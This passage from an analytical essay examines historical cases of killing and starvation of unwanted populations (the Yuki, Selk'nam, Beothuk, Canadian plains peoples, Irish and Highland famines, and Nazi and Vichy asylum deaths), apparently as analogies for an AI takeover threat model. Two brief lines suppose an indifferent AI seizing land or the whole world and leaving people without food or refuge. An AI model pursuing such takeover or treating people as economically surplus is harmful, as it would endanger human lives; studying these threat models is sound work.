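That summer Serranus Hastings, a landowner and former chief justice of California, backed a company of gunmen led by the settler Walter Jarboe. Jarboe promised his men that the state would pay them, or that Hastings would if it did not. Major Edward Johnson, the army's commander in the area, had already told Governor John Weller that "the Indians, and not the whites, need protection". He then reported that Jarboe's men were killing women and children. Weller gave Jarboe a state commission anyway. Less than five months later Jarboe claimed to have killed 283 "warriors" and sent 292 prisoners to the reservation. The state paid $9,347 for the expedition, or about $33 for each killing Jarboe reported.

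The men behind this campaign had different aims, judged by whether their plans would have failed if the victims had survived. Weller had hired Jarboe to kill or capture Yuki outside the reservation, and would apparently have been content if they had all been confined to it. Jarboe told him in December 1859 that "nothing short of extermination" would do, and Weller kept him on for nearly two more months.

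Disease explains less of the Yuki decline than of the decline in California as a whole. Madley found no evidence of a deadly epidemic among the Yuki in these ten years, though venereal infections that settlers spread by rape probably lowered the birth rate. The number of people settlers killed is still uncertain. A newspaper reported 300 to 400 killings in three weeks of 1857, Johnson reported 600 in the year before May 1859, and Jarboe claimed 283. These reports total about 1,200, less than a quarter of the smallest estimate of the population loss.

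Many killings surely went unrecorded, but the witnesses are not always reliable. The settler Dryden Lacock testified that he and his neighbors killed 50 or 60 people on an average trip, according to one version of his deposition, or 15 or 20, according to another.

Hunger killed many of the others. Slave raiders carried off women and children, who disappeared from the count whether or not they died. On the Round Valley Reservation in 1860, people who worked received six or seven ears of corn a day, or between 480 and 910 calories. By 1862 the ration was two or three ears. The reservation owned about 600 cattle at the time.

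### The Selk'nam

The Selk'nam lived on the main island of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which Chile and Argentina had divided. They hunted guanaco, a wild relative of the llama. The best land for guanaco was also the best for sheep, and sheep companies began fencing it in the mid-1880s. As the guanaco grew scarce, the Selk'nam took sheep, and the ranchers hired men to hunt the Selk'nam. By many accounts, a hunter earned a pound sterling for each person he killed and had to bring in the ears as proof.

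The two governments handed out the land and did little to restrain the ranchers, but neither paid for a long campaign like California's. Private employers could do most of the killing because the Selk'nam were few and fought with bows on open plains. The ranchers and the Chilean authorities also shipped captives to a Catholic mission on Dawson Island, where most of them died of tuberculosis and other infections before it closed in 1911.

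The worst period lasted about twenty years. In 1919, the Austrian priest and ethnologist Martin Gusinde counted 279 Selk'nam. There are no reliable figures for how many were shot by hunters and how many died of disease, and historians disagree about the proportions. The order of events closely follows Madley's pattern, with Dawson Island in place of Flinders Island.

### Did forced labor protect Native Californians?

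Many settlers in California wanted both the land and the labor, so Wolfe's distinction between people colonists want for their work and people they want gone is too simple there. If usefulness protects people, those who worked for settlers should have been safer.

Landowners in California's Sacramento Valley needed Native labor in the 1840s. *Saved So Much as Possible for Labour* (Hurtado 1982) describes the estate of John Sutter, a Swiss settler who employed as many as 600 Native people at harvest. In 1847 the valley had fewer than 300 white inhabitants and more than 20,000 Native ones, so landowners had nobody else to cut the wheat. Sutter advised an overseer to punish livestock thieves severely but not to wipe out their people, since landowners were better off if Indians were "saved so much as possible for labour". A few years later in Round Valley, settlers responded to livestock theft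 with massacres.

Sutter also defended his workers against outsiders. In 1840 raiders attacked a village whose men were away bringing in his harvest, killed five people and kidnapped women and children to sell. Sutter caught the raiders and executed them.

Sutter had little interest in whether the population could sustain itself. He hired workers out to other ranchers to pay off his debts, and he had some of his own workers locked up at night in a room without bedding or sanitation. An 1846 census recorded 85 men and only 18 women among the Native people he employed directly, while villages that sent workers only at harvest time had nearly equal numbers of men and women. The population kept falling as families were split up and new diseases spread. Hurtado concludes that those who gained from Sutter's presence did not benefit for long.

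The gold rush removed even this protection. California's non-Native population grew from about 13,000 before the rush to more than 360,000 by 1860, which made each Native worker much easier to replace. After two ranchers were killed in late 1849, vigilantes and soldiers killed 1,000 or more Native people within about six months. According to the USC Shoah Foundation summary, they began with farm and ranch workers in the Napa and Sonoma valleys. The vigilantes were not the employers who benefited from these workers' labor.

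Settlers still wanted enough labor that the state legalized forced work. An 1850 act let courts lease Native adults convicted of loitering to the highest bidder for up to four months, and let settlers keep Native children without pay until the age of 15 or 18. According to News & Review's *A shameful past*, buyers mainly wanted servants and farm workers. By Madley's figures, whites kidnapped and enslaved about 10,000 Native Californians between 1850 and 1863.

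These terms gave employers little reason to care whether a worker survived. A farmer who leased a convict for a few months could lease another if the first died, whereas a planter who bought a slave lost his investment. In 1852 the federal superintendent of Indian affairs in California complained that settlers were catching people for the season and then "turning them out to starve and die". Forced labor clearly did not preserve the Native community in Los Angeles. The census counted 3,669 Native inhabitants there in 1850 and 219 in 1870, though some had presumably moved away or escaped the census takers.

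Slave buyers also wanted only some people. A settler testified in 1860 that one man near Round Valley meant to kill the old and take the young. Mountain men traded Yuki women and girls for three horses each. The slave trade was another danger to anyone too old or weak to sell. Several witnesses said that officials on the reservation fed only those who worked.

Labor protected people best where employers had no substitute for it and were strong enough to stop others from killing their workers. On one ranch in Tierra del Fuego, the employer could also do the latter, at least in part. Lucas Bridges, a missionary's son who had grown up nearby, employed Selk'nam as shearers and fence builders, and his land became a refuge for them. It did not protect them from measles, which killed many of the remaining Selk'nam in the 1920s.

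### Can a colony destroy a people without a plan?

Most of the people who died in California, and perhaps in Tasmania, were not shot. The Australian historian Tony Barta argues that looking for orders to kill therefore misses what happened. He borrowed from Karl Marx the idea that a relation between people can exist regardless of how they feel about it. Marx thought that a factory owner exploits his workers by employing them, even if he is kind. In a passage quoted in *Political economy of genocide in Australia*, Barta says that colonists who live on land taken by force are in "a relationship of genocide" with the people who cannot survive without it. He accepted that on this view perhaps nobody is directly responsible for the deaths.

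Moses thinks this goes too far. He argues that genocide is modeled on homicide, and that the law distinguishes murder from manslaughter and accident by intent. He accepts that British settlement was bound to destroy Aboriginal society and kill vast numbers of people, mainly through disease, malnutrition, alcohol, falling birth rates and fighting between Aboriginal groups. But Britain had instructed its first governor in Australia to treat the inhabitants kindly, and Moses does not consider unintended deaths genocide.

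Other historians define genocide even more narrowly. Henry Reynolds has argued that there was no genocide in Tasmania because the government did not intend one. According to Australian Book Review, Paul Bartrop also requires that state authorities sanction the destruction. He therefore excludes a massacre of Aboriginal people at Warrigal Creek in 1843 but includes the massacre of Cheyenne at Sand Creek, Colorado.

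Madley infers Weller's intent from what the governor did, without requiring a written plan or an order from senior officials. Weller hired a known killer, kept him after reports of massacres, and dismissed him only on leaving office. Madley is more cautious about the officials in Washington. He found no document in which they proposed to destroy the Yuki, but he holds them culpable because they knew what their policies were doing.

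These historians disagree less about the events than about what to call them. Barta better explains how most of the victims died, since cattle can strip a valley of food without any rancher wishing its people harm. But his argument makes the outcome look more inevitable than it was, and the killers themselves often called it inevitable. Governor Peter Burnett told California's legislators in 1851 that a "war of extermination" would continue until the Indians were extinct, and that no human power could prevent it.

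Officials had several ways to prevent it. They could have slaughtered some of the reservation's cattle to feed people, moved the settlers out of Round Valley with money Congress had voted for that purpose, or let soldiers arrest white attackers. The killing seems to have declined when troops returned in December 1862 to enforce martial law in the valley.

Moses adds that the intent to exterminate can develop during colonization, which a purely structural account or a search for early orders would miss. Colonists at first expected to share the land or to see its inhabitants "melt away". When the inhabitants resisted strongly enough to threaten the sheep economy, settlers demanded extermination and governments were prepared to consider it. Moses therefore calls the colonization of Australia "potentially genocidal" from the start. An indifferent AI could develop the same intent if it began by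 taking farmland and people then sabotaged what it had built there.

### What set off the killing

In all three places, the victims lived on land that settlers wanted and could damage the settlers' property there. Organized killing followed the arrival of livestock and grew worse when the victims attacked the animals or their owners. In Tasmania, the killing ended when the survivors left the main island. Confinement to a reservation did not protect the Yuki in the same way, because the reservation lay in the valley that the ranchers wanted. The ranchers grazed their herds on the reservation, broke its fences and shot people who lived there.

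Surprisingly little interference could provoke a massacre. The Yuki had no prospect of winning a rebellion and taking the settlers' income, which is the threat that leads a ruler to kill in the economic model described earlier. By February 1860 they had killed about nine settlers, and most of the ranchers' losses to them were livestock. But settlers also faced little risk or expense in killing them. State law barred Native people from owning guns and from testifying against whites, so the killers were unlikely to be shot or convicted, and the public paid for the largest expeditions. In 1856 a San Francisco newspaper recommended extermination as "the quickest and cheapest remedy" for Indian attacks.

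Some killings were not responses to theft. The first white explorers to enter Round Valley, in 1854, shot perhaps forty people on their first day, before there were any cattle to steal. Contempt for Native people made this easier, though Madley regards racism as the background to these genocides and not their main motive. Settlers also punished whole peoples for what a few had done. A federal agent wrote that settlers killed more than 150 peaceable people in Round Valley in the winter of 1858–59, including small children. By then even harmless Yuki were not safe, because the settlers saw every Yuki as a thief or a future thief.

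A people that kept away from settlers could escape an official campaign against them and still die out. The Beothuk of Newfoundland mostly avoided the colonists who had occupied their coast, and no government set out to exterminate them, but they became extinct.

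## Populations that died after losing food, land or aid

The Beothuk died out mainly because other people took over the places where they found food. These hunters lived mostly along the coast of Newfoundland, within reach of seals, salmon and the caribou of the interior. They could not survive losing the coast because the island had few other sources of food. *The Collapse of the Beothuk World* (Pastore, 1989) explains that it had none of the moose, deer or porcupine that mainland hunters ate when the caribou failed to come. Archaeologists have found that at least three earlier populations there died out before any European arrived, very likely because their prey became scarce.

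The Beothuk of Newfoundland gradually lost access to their hunting and fishing grounds. The French occupied Placentia Bay by 1662 and English settlers lived year-round in Trinity Bay by 1675, which cut the Beothuk off from important seal and caribou grounds. Mi'kmaq hunters from the mainland took over the south coast in the eighteenth century. In the northeast, settlers set up salmon fisheries with weirs and nets that stopped the fish from swimming upstream, where the Beothuk caught them. In the early 1720s the Beothuk wrecked some of these weirs and killed several workers, and the owners hired armed guards. According to Adhikari's *Now We Are Natives*, by the 1770s the Beothuk could hardly reach the salmon, and colonists had nearly wiped out the seabirds for their feathers.

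The survivors retreated inland along the Exploits River. Animal bones from one of their late camps show that they ate almost nothing but caribou and tried to hunt it all year. They buried one child in a woman's legging made of five pieces of skin, most of them patched.

Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Disappearance of the Beothuk* puts the number of Beothuk at about 350 in 1768 and 72 in 1811. In 1823 trappers found three starving Beothuk women. One of them, Shanawdithit, thought that no more than 15 of her people were left. All three women died of tuberculosis, Shanawdithit last, in 1829. Some Beothuk may have joined neighboring peoples, and people who claim Beothuk ancestry today reject the word "extinction".

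Isolation made the Beothuk more vulnerable. Elsewhere in North America, European traders relied on Indigenous trappers for furs, which gave the traders some reason to want them alive. The Beothuk had little need to trade because they could collect nails and scrap iron from fishing stations that crews left empty each winter. Settlers, for their part, trapped their own furs. Missionaries and government agents did not come either. Pastore concludes that the Beothuk had nobody to protect them from the settlers who competed with them for food.

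Historians disagree about how much killing contributed to the Beothuk's decline. Popular writers once wrote that settlers murdered the Beothuk for fun. The archaeologist Donald Holly told Hakai Magazine that losing their livelihood did them more harm than the fighting. Adhikari calls their destruction a genocide and stresses that the authorities mostly ignored settlers' violence. The recorded killings are too few to explain the population's fall from 350 to 72, but few settlers left written records, and in such a small population even one or two killings a year would have mattered.

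The British government belongs in the third of Marcus's four degrees, indifference. It appointed no governor until 1729, and most governors after that were naval officers who spent a few weeks each summer in port. The scale fits the fishermen less well because Marcus designed it for governments. Apart from the shootings, the deaths the fishermen caused were by-product deaths, because they wanted salmon and would have taken as much if nobody had lived upstream.

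### The Canadian plains

The Cree, Blackfoot and Nakoda of the Canadian plains had lived on bison. By 1879 hunting had left almost no bison there, and these peoples came to depend on the government, which had food to give. The government had promised help in a "general famine" in Treaty 6, which it made with the Cree and their neighbors in 1876. But Prime Minister John A. Macdonald wanted the plains for a railway and wheat farmers, and had little use for the labor of bison hunters.

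Canadian officials used rations to make bands sign treaties and move to reserves. Bands that had not signed a treaty received little or no food until they did. Thousands of people had gathered in the Cypress Hills, near the United States border, and officials told them to go to reserves elsewhere if they wanted to eat. The Cree leader Big Bear, who had held out for better terms, signed in December 1882 because his followers were starving. The next year the government closed Fort Walsh, the post in the hills where police had handed out food.

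The government also wanted to save money. In 1882 Macdonald assured the House of Commons that his agents were keeping costs down by "refusing food until the Indians are on the verge of starvation".

In *Clearing the Plains* (2013), the historian James Daschuk links this hunger to the tuberculosis that spread through the reserves, and argues that the government deliberately withheld food to clear land for settlement. Macdonald's defenders reply that his government spent heavily on rations and that the opposition attacked it for spending too much. Both accounts can be true, since a government can spend heavily on food and still use it to control people.

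This policy best fits Marcus's second degree. Like the Ethiopian government in the 1980s, the Canadian government needed people to be hungry but did not need them to die. It kept withholding food after its own agents reported deaths. *Towards a Social Theory of Genocidal Starvation* (De Waal, 2025) argues that even handing out rations can be part of an operation to destroy a society. On the plains, people who accepted the food survived but lost their independence, because they had to live where the government put them.

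### Ireland

In Ireland, potato blight destroyed both poor people's food and the demand for their labor. Just before the famine, about a third of the country's 8.5 million people ate almost nothing but potatoes, and a grown man ate 4 to 5 kilos a day. Farmers also paid most of the million or so farm laborers in potatoes. The blight ruined about a third of the crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846, so farmers had nothing to pay their workers with. Ó Gráda (2018), in *The Next World and the New World*, argues that the blight made much of this population redundant because the farming that had employed them could not continue without the potato.

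The government tried three kinds of relief, beginning with public works, which employed 700,000 people at their height in the spring of 1847. The pay was too low to feed a family, and malnourished men built roads on hillsides in winter. Soup kitchens then fed nearly three million people a day, and deaths seem to have fallen sharply while they were open. The government closed most of them in mid-August 1847 because it expected a good harvest and feared that free food would demoralize the poor.

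From then on the poor had to rely on 130 workhouses and on whatever food local boards chose to give out. Under an act of June 1847, Irish property owners had to pay the whole cost through local taxes, so the districts with the most starving people had the heaviest burden and the least money. In Parsonstown, in the midlands, the board refused to feed anyone outside the workhouse. The historian Andrés Eiríksson, whose work Ó Gráda discusses, blames the overcrowding that followed for many unnecessary deaths. About a quarter of the famine's excess deaths occurred in workhouses, mostly from infectious disease.

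The same act contained the quarter-acre clause, proposed by the Irish landlord William Gregory, which denied relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre of land. A family with three acres therefore had to choose between food now and the land to grow food next year. If they gave up the land, they depended on relief for as long as it lasted. By the dependence test, the clause brings British policy closer to withdrawal of subsistence than to failure to rescue, even though the government had not caused the blight.

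Landlords had a financial reason to clear small tenants from their estates, because they paid the poor tax on holdings valued at £4 a year or less. The police began counting evictions in 1849, and by 1854 they had recorded nearly 250,000 people as permanently evicted.

Irish farmers plowed less and kept more animals after the famine. Grazing suited the emptier land, labor cost more once the potato was gone, and prices for cattle and other products that need much land and few workers rose relative to crop prices. Landlords' rents fell by as much as a third during the famine, but Ó Gráda finds in *Ireland's Great Famine* that higher prices and prompter payment later more than made up for any income lost from having fewer tenants. The landlords' eventual gains are weak evidence that anyone had planned this outcome.

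Ireland's Great Famine killed about one million people, or one in eight, and about another million emigrated. In some western counties a quarter of the population died, but in Down and Wexford, on the east coast, hardly anyone did. In Partry, a remote parish in the west, the priest Peter Ward reported in May 1849 that 1,900 people had died and that more than 700 families were wandering without food or shelter. His appeal brought him a donation of one pound. Ó Gráda finds Ward's numbers plausible, since the parish's population fell from 4,505 in 1841 to 3,073 in 1851.

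### Did the British government mean to kill?

The Irish nationalist John Mitchel accused the British government of creating the Irish famine, and the writer Tim Pat Coogan argued in *The Famine Plot* (2012) that the government's conduct amounted to genocide. Most academic historians reject the charge of genocide because they have found no evidence that ministers set out to destroy the Irish people.

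The case for intent rests largely on what ministers believed. According to Ó Gráda, the belief that God had sent the blight to remedy overpopulation influenced policy at the height of the crisis. Officials feared that if they were too kind, the Irish would not learn the lesson. Charles Wood, who controlled the money as chancellor of the exchequer, thought Ireland's population had to fall before the country could be safe. In 1849 he told the House of Commons that the population had fallen through emigration and deaths from hunger and disease.

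The soup kitchens are evidence against an intention to exterminate, since a government with that aim would probably not have fed more than a third of the population. They also make the later deaths harder to excuse, because ministers knew by August 1847 that they could feed three million people a day and still stopped doing so.

Some historians stress the limits on what ministers could do. The economic historian Charles Read argues that financial pressure made the British government feel unable to borrow for relief after early 1847. Ó Gráda replies that this is still an argument about human choices, and asks how many people died because the government felt this way. By then the Treasury had spent about £8 million on Irish relief, nearly 2 percent of national income, and had intended most of it as loans for Irish taxpayers to repay.

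Ministers who wanted larger farms and fewer paupers needed small tenants to leave the land, but not to die. In March 1847 a group of landlords and politicians proposed sending 1.5 million people to Canada over three years. This would have emptied the land without a famine, but the government refused to pay for it. The refusal is consistent with an intent to kill, but also with a concern mainly about cost, which was Wood's main objection.

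On Marcus's scale, Britain's public works of 1846–47 resemble the fourth degree, in which a government tries to help and does it badly. The second degree better fits British policy after August 1847, because ministers had removed a form of relief that worked, attached conditions to the rest that deprived people of their land, and kept to this course for years while reports of deaths came in. An Irish landlord, William Monsell, had warned a parliamentary committee in June 1847 that famine and disease would destroy a large part of the population unless it had the means to emigrate.

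### Why the Highlands did not starve

In 1846 the blight also reached the western Highlands and islands of Scotland, where landlords wanted their tenants even less than Irish landlords did. Devine (1987) describes how the tenants had lost their economic value. Sheep farmers needed only one shepherd for every 600 sheep. Landlords had moved many families to small coastal plots, where they burned seaweed to make alkali for soap and glass. The industry employed 25,000 to 30,000 people by 1815 but collapsed in the 1820s, and the families remained on plots too small to live on without potatoes. Most tenants had no lease, so a landlord could evict them with a writ from the local court.

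The Highland death rate rose in the first winter but was back to normal in 1847, although the potato went on failing for years. The authorities thought no better of Highlanders than of the Irish. According to Arnaud's *Famine, Relief and Resistance* (2022), the main relief charity, the Central Board, accused Highlanders of "unconquerable idleness" and believed that God had sent the famine. A man received a pound and a half of meal for a day's work, and in 1848 the Board cut this to one pound for anyone who worked without enough enthusiasm. In one parish on Skye, only ten men turned up to build roads that April. Scottish law did not help either, since able-bodied people had no right to relief. Contempt and a belief in providence were common to both famines, so they cannot by themselves explain why so many more people died in Ireland.

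Scale explains part of the difference. At most 200,000 Highlanders were at risk, compared with about three million people in Ireland. The Highlanders also lived next to an industrial economy that had money and jobs. The Free Church of Scotland arranged for more than 3,000 men to travel south to build railways and earn money for their families. Highlanders also ate fewer potatoes than the Irish poor.

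The Central Board raised £209,376, or about a pound for each person at risk. The Treasury had spent well over twice as much per head in Ireland by the summer of 1847, so the size of the relief fund alone does not explain the outcome. But the Board kept operating until September 1850. In Ireland, the Treasury largely stopped paying in 1847, and it had spent much of its money on public works that did little good.

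Landlords mattered more. Many Irish landowners were deep in debt, and the courts made it so hard to seize a bankrupt estate that insolvent owners could keep their land for decades. Highland estates changed hands more often, and many now belonged to men who had made fortunes elsewhere. James Matheson, who had grown rich in the China trade, spent £33,000 in three years on his tenants on the island of Lewis. The owners of the Sutherland estate, notorious for evicting thousands a generation earlier, spent £18,000 on relief. Elizabeth Grant, who had grown up on a Highland estate and was now a landlord in Ireland, noticed the contrast early in the crisis, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Memoirs shed light on Irish famine*.

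The government also pressed landlords who could pay for relief but would not. Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official who supervised relief in both countries, wrote in September 1846 that Highlanders could not "under any circumstances, be allowed to starve". Officials inspected estates and threatened to recover the cost of relief by selling land.

Devine writes that from the 1840s, landlords who had paid for food evicted people to reduce the population, because they feared that continuing to pay for relief would ruin them. Many tenants could choose only between eviction and eviction with a ticket to Canada or Australia, and about 16,000 people emigrated with help from landlords or charities. The historians James Hunter and Eric Richards disagree about how freely these emigrants left. Hunter thinks they went half-willingly after years of poverty, while Richards thinks extreme duress made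 them accept their removal.

John Gordon of Cluny violently cleared his tenants from Barra in the late 1840s, and some deaths followed. He had also pressed the local poor law board to refuse assistance. His conduct comes closest to Marcus's second degree, but the Highlands as a whole hardly belong on a scale of famine crimes. Even Gordon paid for his tenants' passage to Canada, whereas Ó Gráda remarks that most Irish landlords just evicted theirs.

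Earlier evictions may also have saved lives in the 1840s. They had forced people from their homes, but they had left fewer people dependent on the potato when it failed. By one estimate, 80,000 Highlanders might have died in the shortage of 1836–37 without outside relief, so the region had already come close to a disaster like Ireland's.

### What decided who survived

The hungriest people in Ireland could not afford to leave. The passage to America cost a farm laborer more than half a year's wages, so better-off farmers and laborers went and the poorest stayed. Britain was cheaper to reach and took in more than 300,000 Irish people between 1841 and 1851. But each British parish had to support its own poor, and from June 1847 local authorities could more easily send Irish paupers back. They returned 67,513 between 1847 and 1853.

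A few people escaped because someone else paid for their passage. The Marquess of Lansdowne owned a large estate around Kenmare, in the southwest, where the workhouse had room for 500 people but held or supported more than 3,300 by April 1851. His agent, William Steuart Trench, estimated that paying for these tenants to emigrate would cost less than supporting them at home. In terms of the economic model described earlier, a single payment would end the cost of upkeep, so Lansdowne had a reason to pay even if he did not care about his tenants.

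Most of the people he sent were close to entering the workhouse when they left, and many spoke no English. Ó Gráda traced some of them through the records of a New York savings bank. Their median first deposit was $99, about three months' wages, compared with $60 for Irish customers as a whole. They settled in one of the city's worst slums and mostly stayed there, but they made a living. This is good evidence that the people whom officials dismissed as unfit to emigrate could have managed it, though the bank records cover only those who opened an account.

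The government tried something similar on a small scale between 1848 and 1850, when it shipped just over 4,000 orphan girls from Irish workhouses to Australia, which was short of servants and women. The scheme ended because colonists objected to paying for it, and some also disliked Catholics. Ó Gráda estimates that half the £4.5 million spent on public works in 1846–47 could have paid for 200,000 people to emigrate.

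The table compares the four cases by what might have saved people. The last column gives the nearest of Marcus's degrees.

| Case | A way out | Aid from outside | Someone willing to pay | Marcus's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beothuk | Inland, where food was scarce; perhaps to neighboring peoples | Almost none | Nobody | Third |
| Canadian plains | Reserves, on the government's terms | Rations with conditions | The government, reluctantly | Second |
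| Ireland | Britain or America, for those who could afford it | Large until August 1847, then little | A few landlords | Fourth, then second |
| Scottish Highlands | Work in the Lowlands; assisted emigration | A charity fund until 1850 | Many landlords, partly under pressure | Mostly none; second on Barra |

Most of those who did pay had something to gain. Highland landlords wanted to end a continuing expense, and Canadian officials wanted control of the plains. Their help lasted only as long as these reasons did, and people often had to give up their homes to get it. It also depended on people having somewhere else to go. An AI that had taken over the whole world might leave people with nowhere to emigrate to and no outsiders to send food.

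### Land without jobs today

In *To Make Live or Let Die?* (2009), the anthropologist Tania Li finds that large numbers of people in rural Asia have lost access to land through a new round of enclosures, while governments have cut programs that once supported them. Factory jobs have not made up for the lost land. Li calls these people surplus to the needs of capital. She thinks it implausible to treat them, as economists often have, as a reserve of labor that employers will eventually want.

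Li argues partly against the World Bank, which expected in its 2008 report on agriculture that each country would in time move from farming to factory work. *Surplus Populations* argues that factories in China don't help highlanders pushed off their land in Sulawesi, an Indonesian island where she did fieldwork. Those highlanders also can't easily cross an ocean to settle in another country, as more than fifty million Europeans did from the 1840s on.

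Li then asks who would keep such people alive, and why. She takes the phrase "make live" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it to describe how modern states manage the health and size of their populations. Li objects that Foucault wrote little about why authorities protect one group and abandon another when they could help both.

She looks for an answer by comparing India with Indonesia. In India, campaigners and courts turned food programs into legal rights, and in 2005 parliament guaranteed rural households a hundred days of paid work a year. In Indonesia, the army and its allies killed hundreds of thousands of people on the left in 1965–66, including many who had organized peasants to demand land. Decades later, the rural poor had few organizations that could press the government for help. On this account, poor people survive less because anyone needs their work than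 because they or their allies can make governments pay for aid.

The Irish famine supports part of Li's argument, since Ireland had members of parliament who pleaded for help but lacked the votes to change the policy. India also shows how far a legal right can fall short of what people need. When Li was writing, underweight children were considerably more common there than in Indonesia.

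## Populations that met both starvation and killing

The Yuki and the Irish poor lived in such different circumstances that it is hard to explain by comparing them why settlers shot the Yuki and ministers let the Irish starve. Populations that faced both starvation and killing within a few years, often under the same government, provide better evidence. They include psychiatric patients in Europe, Jews in the ghettos of occupied Poland, and the Herero and Nama of what is now Namibia. In each case, officials wrote down some of their reasons for preferring one method to another.

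### Asylums in the First World War

Psychiatric patients starved during the First World War, before any government had a policy of killing them. The historian Heinz Faulstich estimated that hunger and related diseases killed about 70,000 patients in German asylums. The Allied blockade had helped push official rations below what an adult needs to live. Other Germans could get more food on the black market or from relatives with farms, but patients in locked wards had to live on what the asylum gave them.

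Food was much less scarce in Britain, yet about one in five asylum patients in England and Wales died in 1918, roughly twice the prewar rate. The army had taken over some asylums to treat wounded soldiers, and the authorities had crowded the displaced patients into the rest. Attendants left to fight, asylums cut the patients' diet, and tuberculosis spread through the wards. Influenza added to the deaths in 1918. In both countries, most of these deaths were a by-product of the war effort, although asylum doctors could see from their registers that deaths were rising.

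Two years after the war the German jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a pamphlet in favor of killing incurable patients. Hoche included an estimate of what it cost to keep them.

### Gas, then hunger and drugs

In October 1939 Hitler authorized selected doctors to kill patients they judged incurable, and backdated the document to September 1, the day the war began. The program became known as T4, after its address in Berlin, Tiergartenstrasse 4. *Mission sur le drame que les personnes handicapées mentales ou malades psychiques* (Azéma, 2015), a report to the French government, gives the program's motives as racial purity and, once the war had started, the wish to get rid of "useless mouths". Asylums had to report what work each patient did, and historians who examined the surviving files have found that patients who worked well were much more likely to survive.

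Buses took the selected patients to one of six killing centers, where the staff gassed them with carbon monoxide. By August 1941 they had killed about 70,000 people. One official calculated that these deaths would save the state 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years.

The centers were hard to hide. Neighbors saw buses arrive full and leave empty, and some families received letters that gave an impossible cause of death, such as appendicitis in a patient who had no appendix. On August 3, 1941, Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from the pulpit and asked what would happen to disabled soldiers if the state could kill unproductive people. Three weeks later Hitler stopped the gassing of asylum patients. Azéma attributes this to the bishops' protests, but Hitler may also have stopped it because the planners had by then killed about as many patients as they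 originally intended.

The killing continued in ordinary hospitals, where doctors and nurses gave patients overdoses of sedatives or let them starve. In November 1942 the Bavarian interior ministry told its asylums to give less food to patients who did no useful work. Valentin Faltlhauser, the director at Kaufbeuren, had devised a diet of boiled vegetables with almost no fat that killed patients within about three months. Hospitals could starve patients without buses or a gas chamber and record the cause of death as pneumonia. The doctors intended the patients to die, so this was lethal neglect of Marcus's first degree, intentional starvation.

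Azéma puts the number of sick and disabled people killed outside the original gassing program at about 150,000. They included prisoners in concentration camps and psychiatric patients in occupied Poland and the Soviet Union, where the Germans killed patients systematically. The Germans presumably felt less need for discretion there, since bishops could not embarrass them with public protests.

### Hunger in French asylums

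Patients in French asylums starved in the same years, but almost none were gassed. After France's defeat in 1940, Marshal Philippe Pétain's government at Vichy collaborated with the German occupiers. T4 reached French patients only in Alsace, which Hitler regarded as German. The Germans sent 49 patients from one hospital there to the gas chamber at Hadamar. Hitler had no comparable plan for the rest of France because, in Azéma's account, he saw the French as future vassals and did not care about their racial quality.

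French psychiatric hospitals recorded 78,287 deaths between 1940 and 1945. Historians estimate how many of these hunger caused by subtracting the deaths they would expect at prewar rates, which ranged from 3 to 10 percent a year according to Legg's *The Impact of War and Occupation in Psychiatric Hospitals in France* (2017). The historian Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen, whose 2007 book is the fullest study, estimated about 45,000 excess deaths. *Mortality of psychiatric inpatients in France during World War II* (2009), a demographic study, gives 45,500, and Lemoine and Stahl's *Conditions of life and death of psychiatric patients in France* (2017) gives 48,588 for 1940 to 1944 alone.

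In 1941 almost a third of male patients and more than a fifth of female patients died. At Le Vinatier, a large hospital outside Lyon, 42 percent of the patients died of hunger and exposure in 1942, its worst year.

The shortage began with German requisitions. In 1942–43 Germany took nearly a quarter of France's meat and 17 percent of its bread grain. In the summer of 1942 the official ration for a working adult was 1,430 calories a day, while nutritionists thought people needed 2,200 on average, so nearly everyone had to find extra food. Psychiatric patients could not go out to buy it, and many received no parcels from relatives. Most hospitals had a vegetable garden or a farm, but the authorities requisitioned part of the harvest and some staff stole from the kitchens.

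Determined staff could still do a good deal to feed patients. Birley (2002) reports in *Famine* that a mother superior at Le Puy had bought a bargeload of rice before the occupation. The superintendent at Le Vinatier, by contrast, worked hard to make a protein food from slaughterhouse blood but insisted that the already wealthy hospital sell its farm produce. Gaston Ferdière, a psychiatrist at Rodez in the rural south, bought food on the black market and encouraged his patients to grow their own. The writer Antonin Artaud arrived there from an asylum near Paris in February 1943, filthy and horribly thin, and soon gained 13 kilos.

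### Did Vichy exterminate its patients?

The psychiatrist Max Lafont, who had trained at Le Vinatier, called his 1987 book on these deaths *L'Extermination douce*, or "gentle extermination". Patrick Lemoine, another psychiatrist at the hospital, wrote in the preface to a 1998 novel that he could not find out whether Vichy had ordered the deaths, and suggested that instructions might have come from T4. In 2017 Lemoine and Stahl were still asking whether the cause was a lack of rations or "something more sinister".

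They had some grounds for suspicion. Prisons faced similar shortages, but fewer prisoners starved. In March 1942 Serge Huard, the health minister, said that extra rations could go only to the active part of the population, "to children and to workers". Another official told the superintendent of a hospital near Grenoble to give more food only to patients likely to recover and take their place in society. Pétain also admired the surgeon Alexis Carrel, who had recommended euthanasia for some mentally ill criminals, although Birley finds no evidence that Carrel directly influenced policy.

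Von Bueltzingsloewen concluded that neither the German nor the French authorities wanted or planned the famine in the asylums. Nobody has found an order to let patients die, and at first asylum patients received the same rations as patients in general hospitals. Lhuissier's review of the book, *Comptes rendus de lecture*, describes how badly prepared the asylums were. Their population had grown by nearly 70 percent between 1920 and 1940, and many psychiatrists at first mistook starvation for a lack of vitamins. The deaths in old people's homes are further evidence against a plan aimed at the mentally ill. These homes had about 50,000 excess deaths, though they housed many more people than the asylums, and they received less extra food.

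After psychiatrists protested at a congress in Montpellier, the government changed its mind. A circular of December 4, 1942, gave all psychiatric patients about 220 extra calories a day and put a quarter of them on a richer diet that hospitals had mostly kept for tuberculosis patients. The wife of Max Bonnafous, the new minister for food supplies, was a psychiatrist and the daughter of a psychiatrist, and she probably influenced him.

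At Maison-Blanche, a hospital in the Paris region, the death rate fell from 29.4 percent in 1942 to 18 percent in 1943. Death rates also fell nationally but did not return to prewar levels until 1946. The extra food was not the only reason for the decline. Lhuissier notes that hospitals had fewer patients by then and had reorganized their farms, and that many of the weakest patients had already died. But even Lucien Bonnafé, a psychiatrist who was one of Vichy's harshest critics, accepted that the circular had eased the famine.

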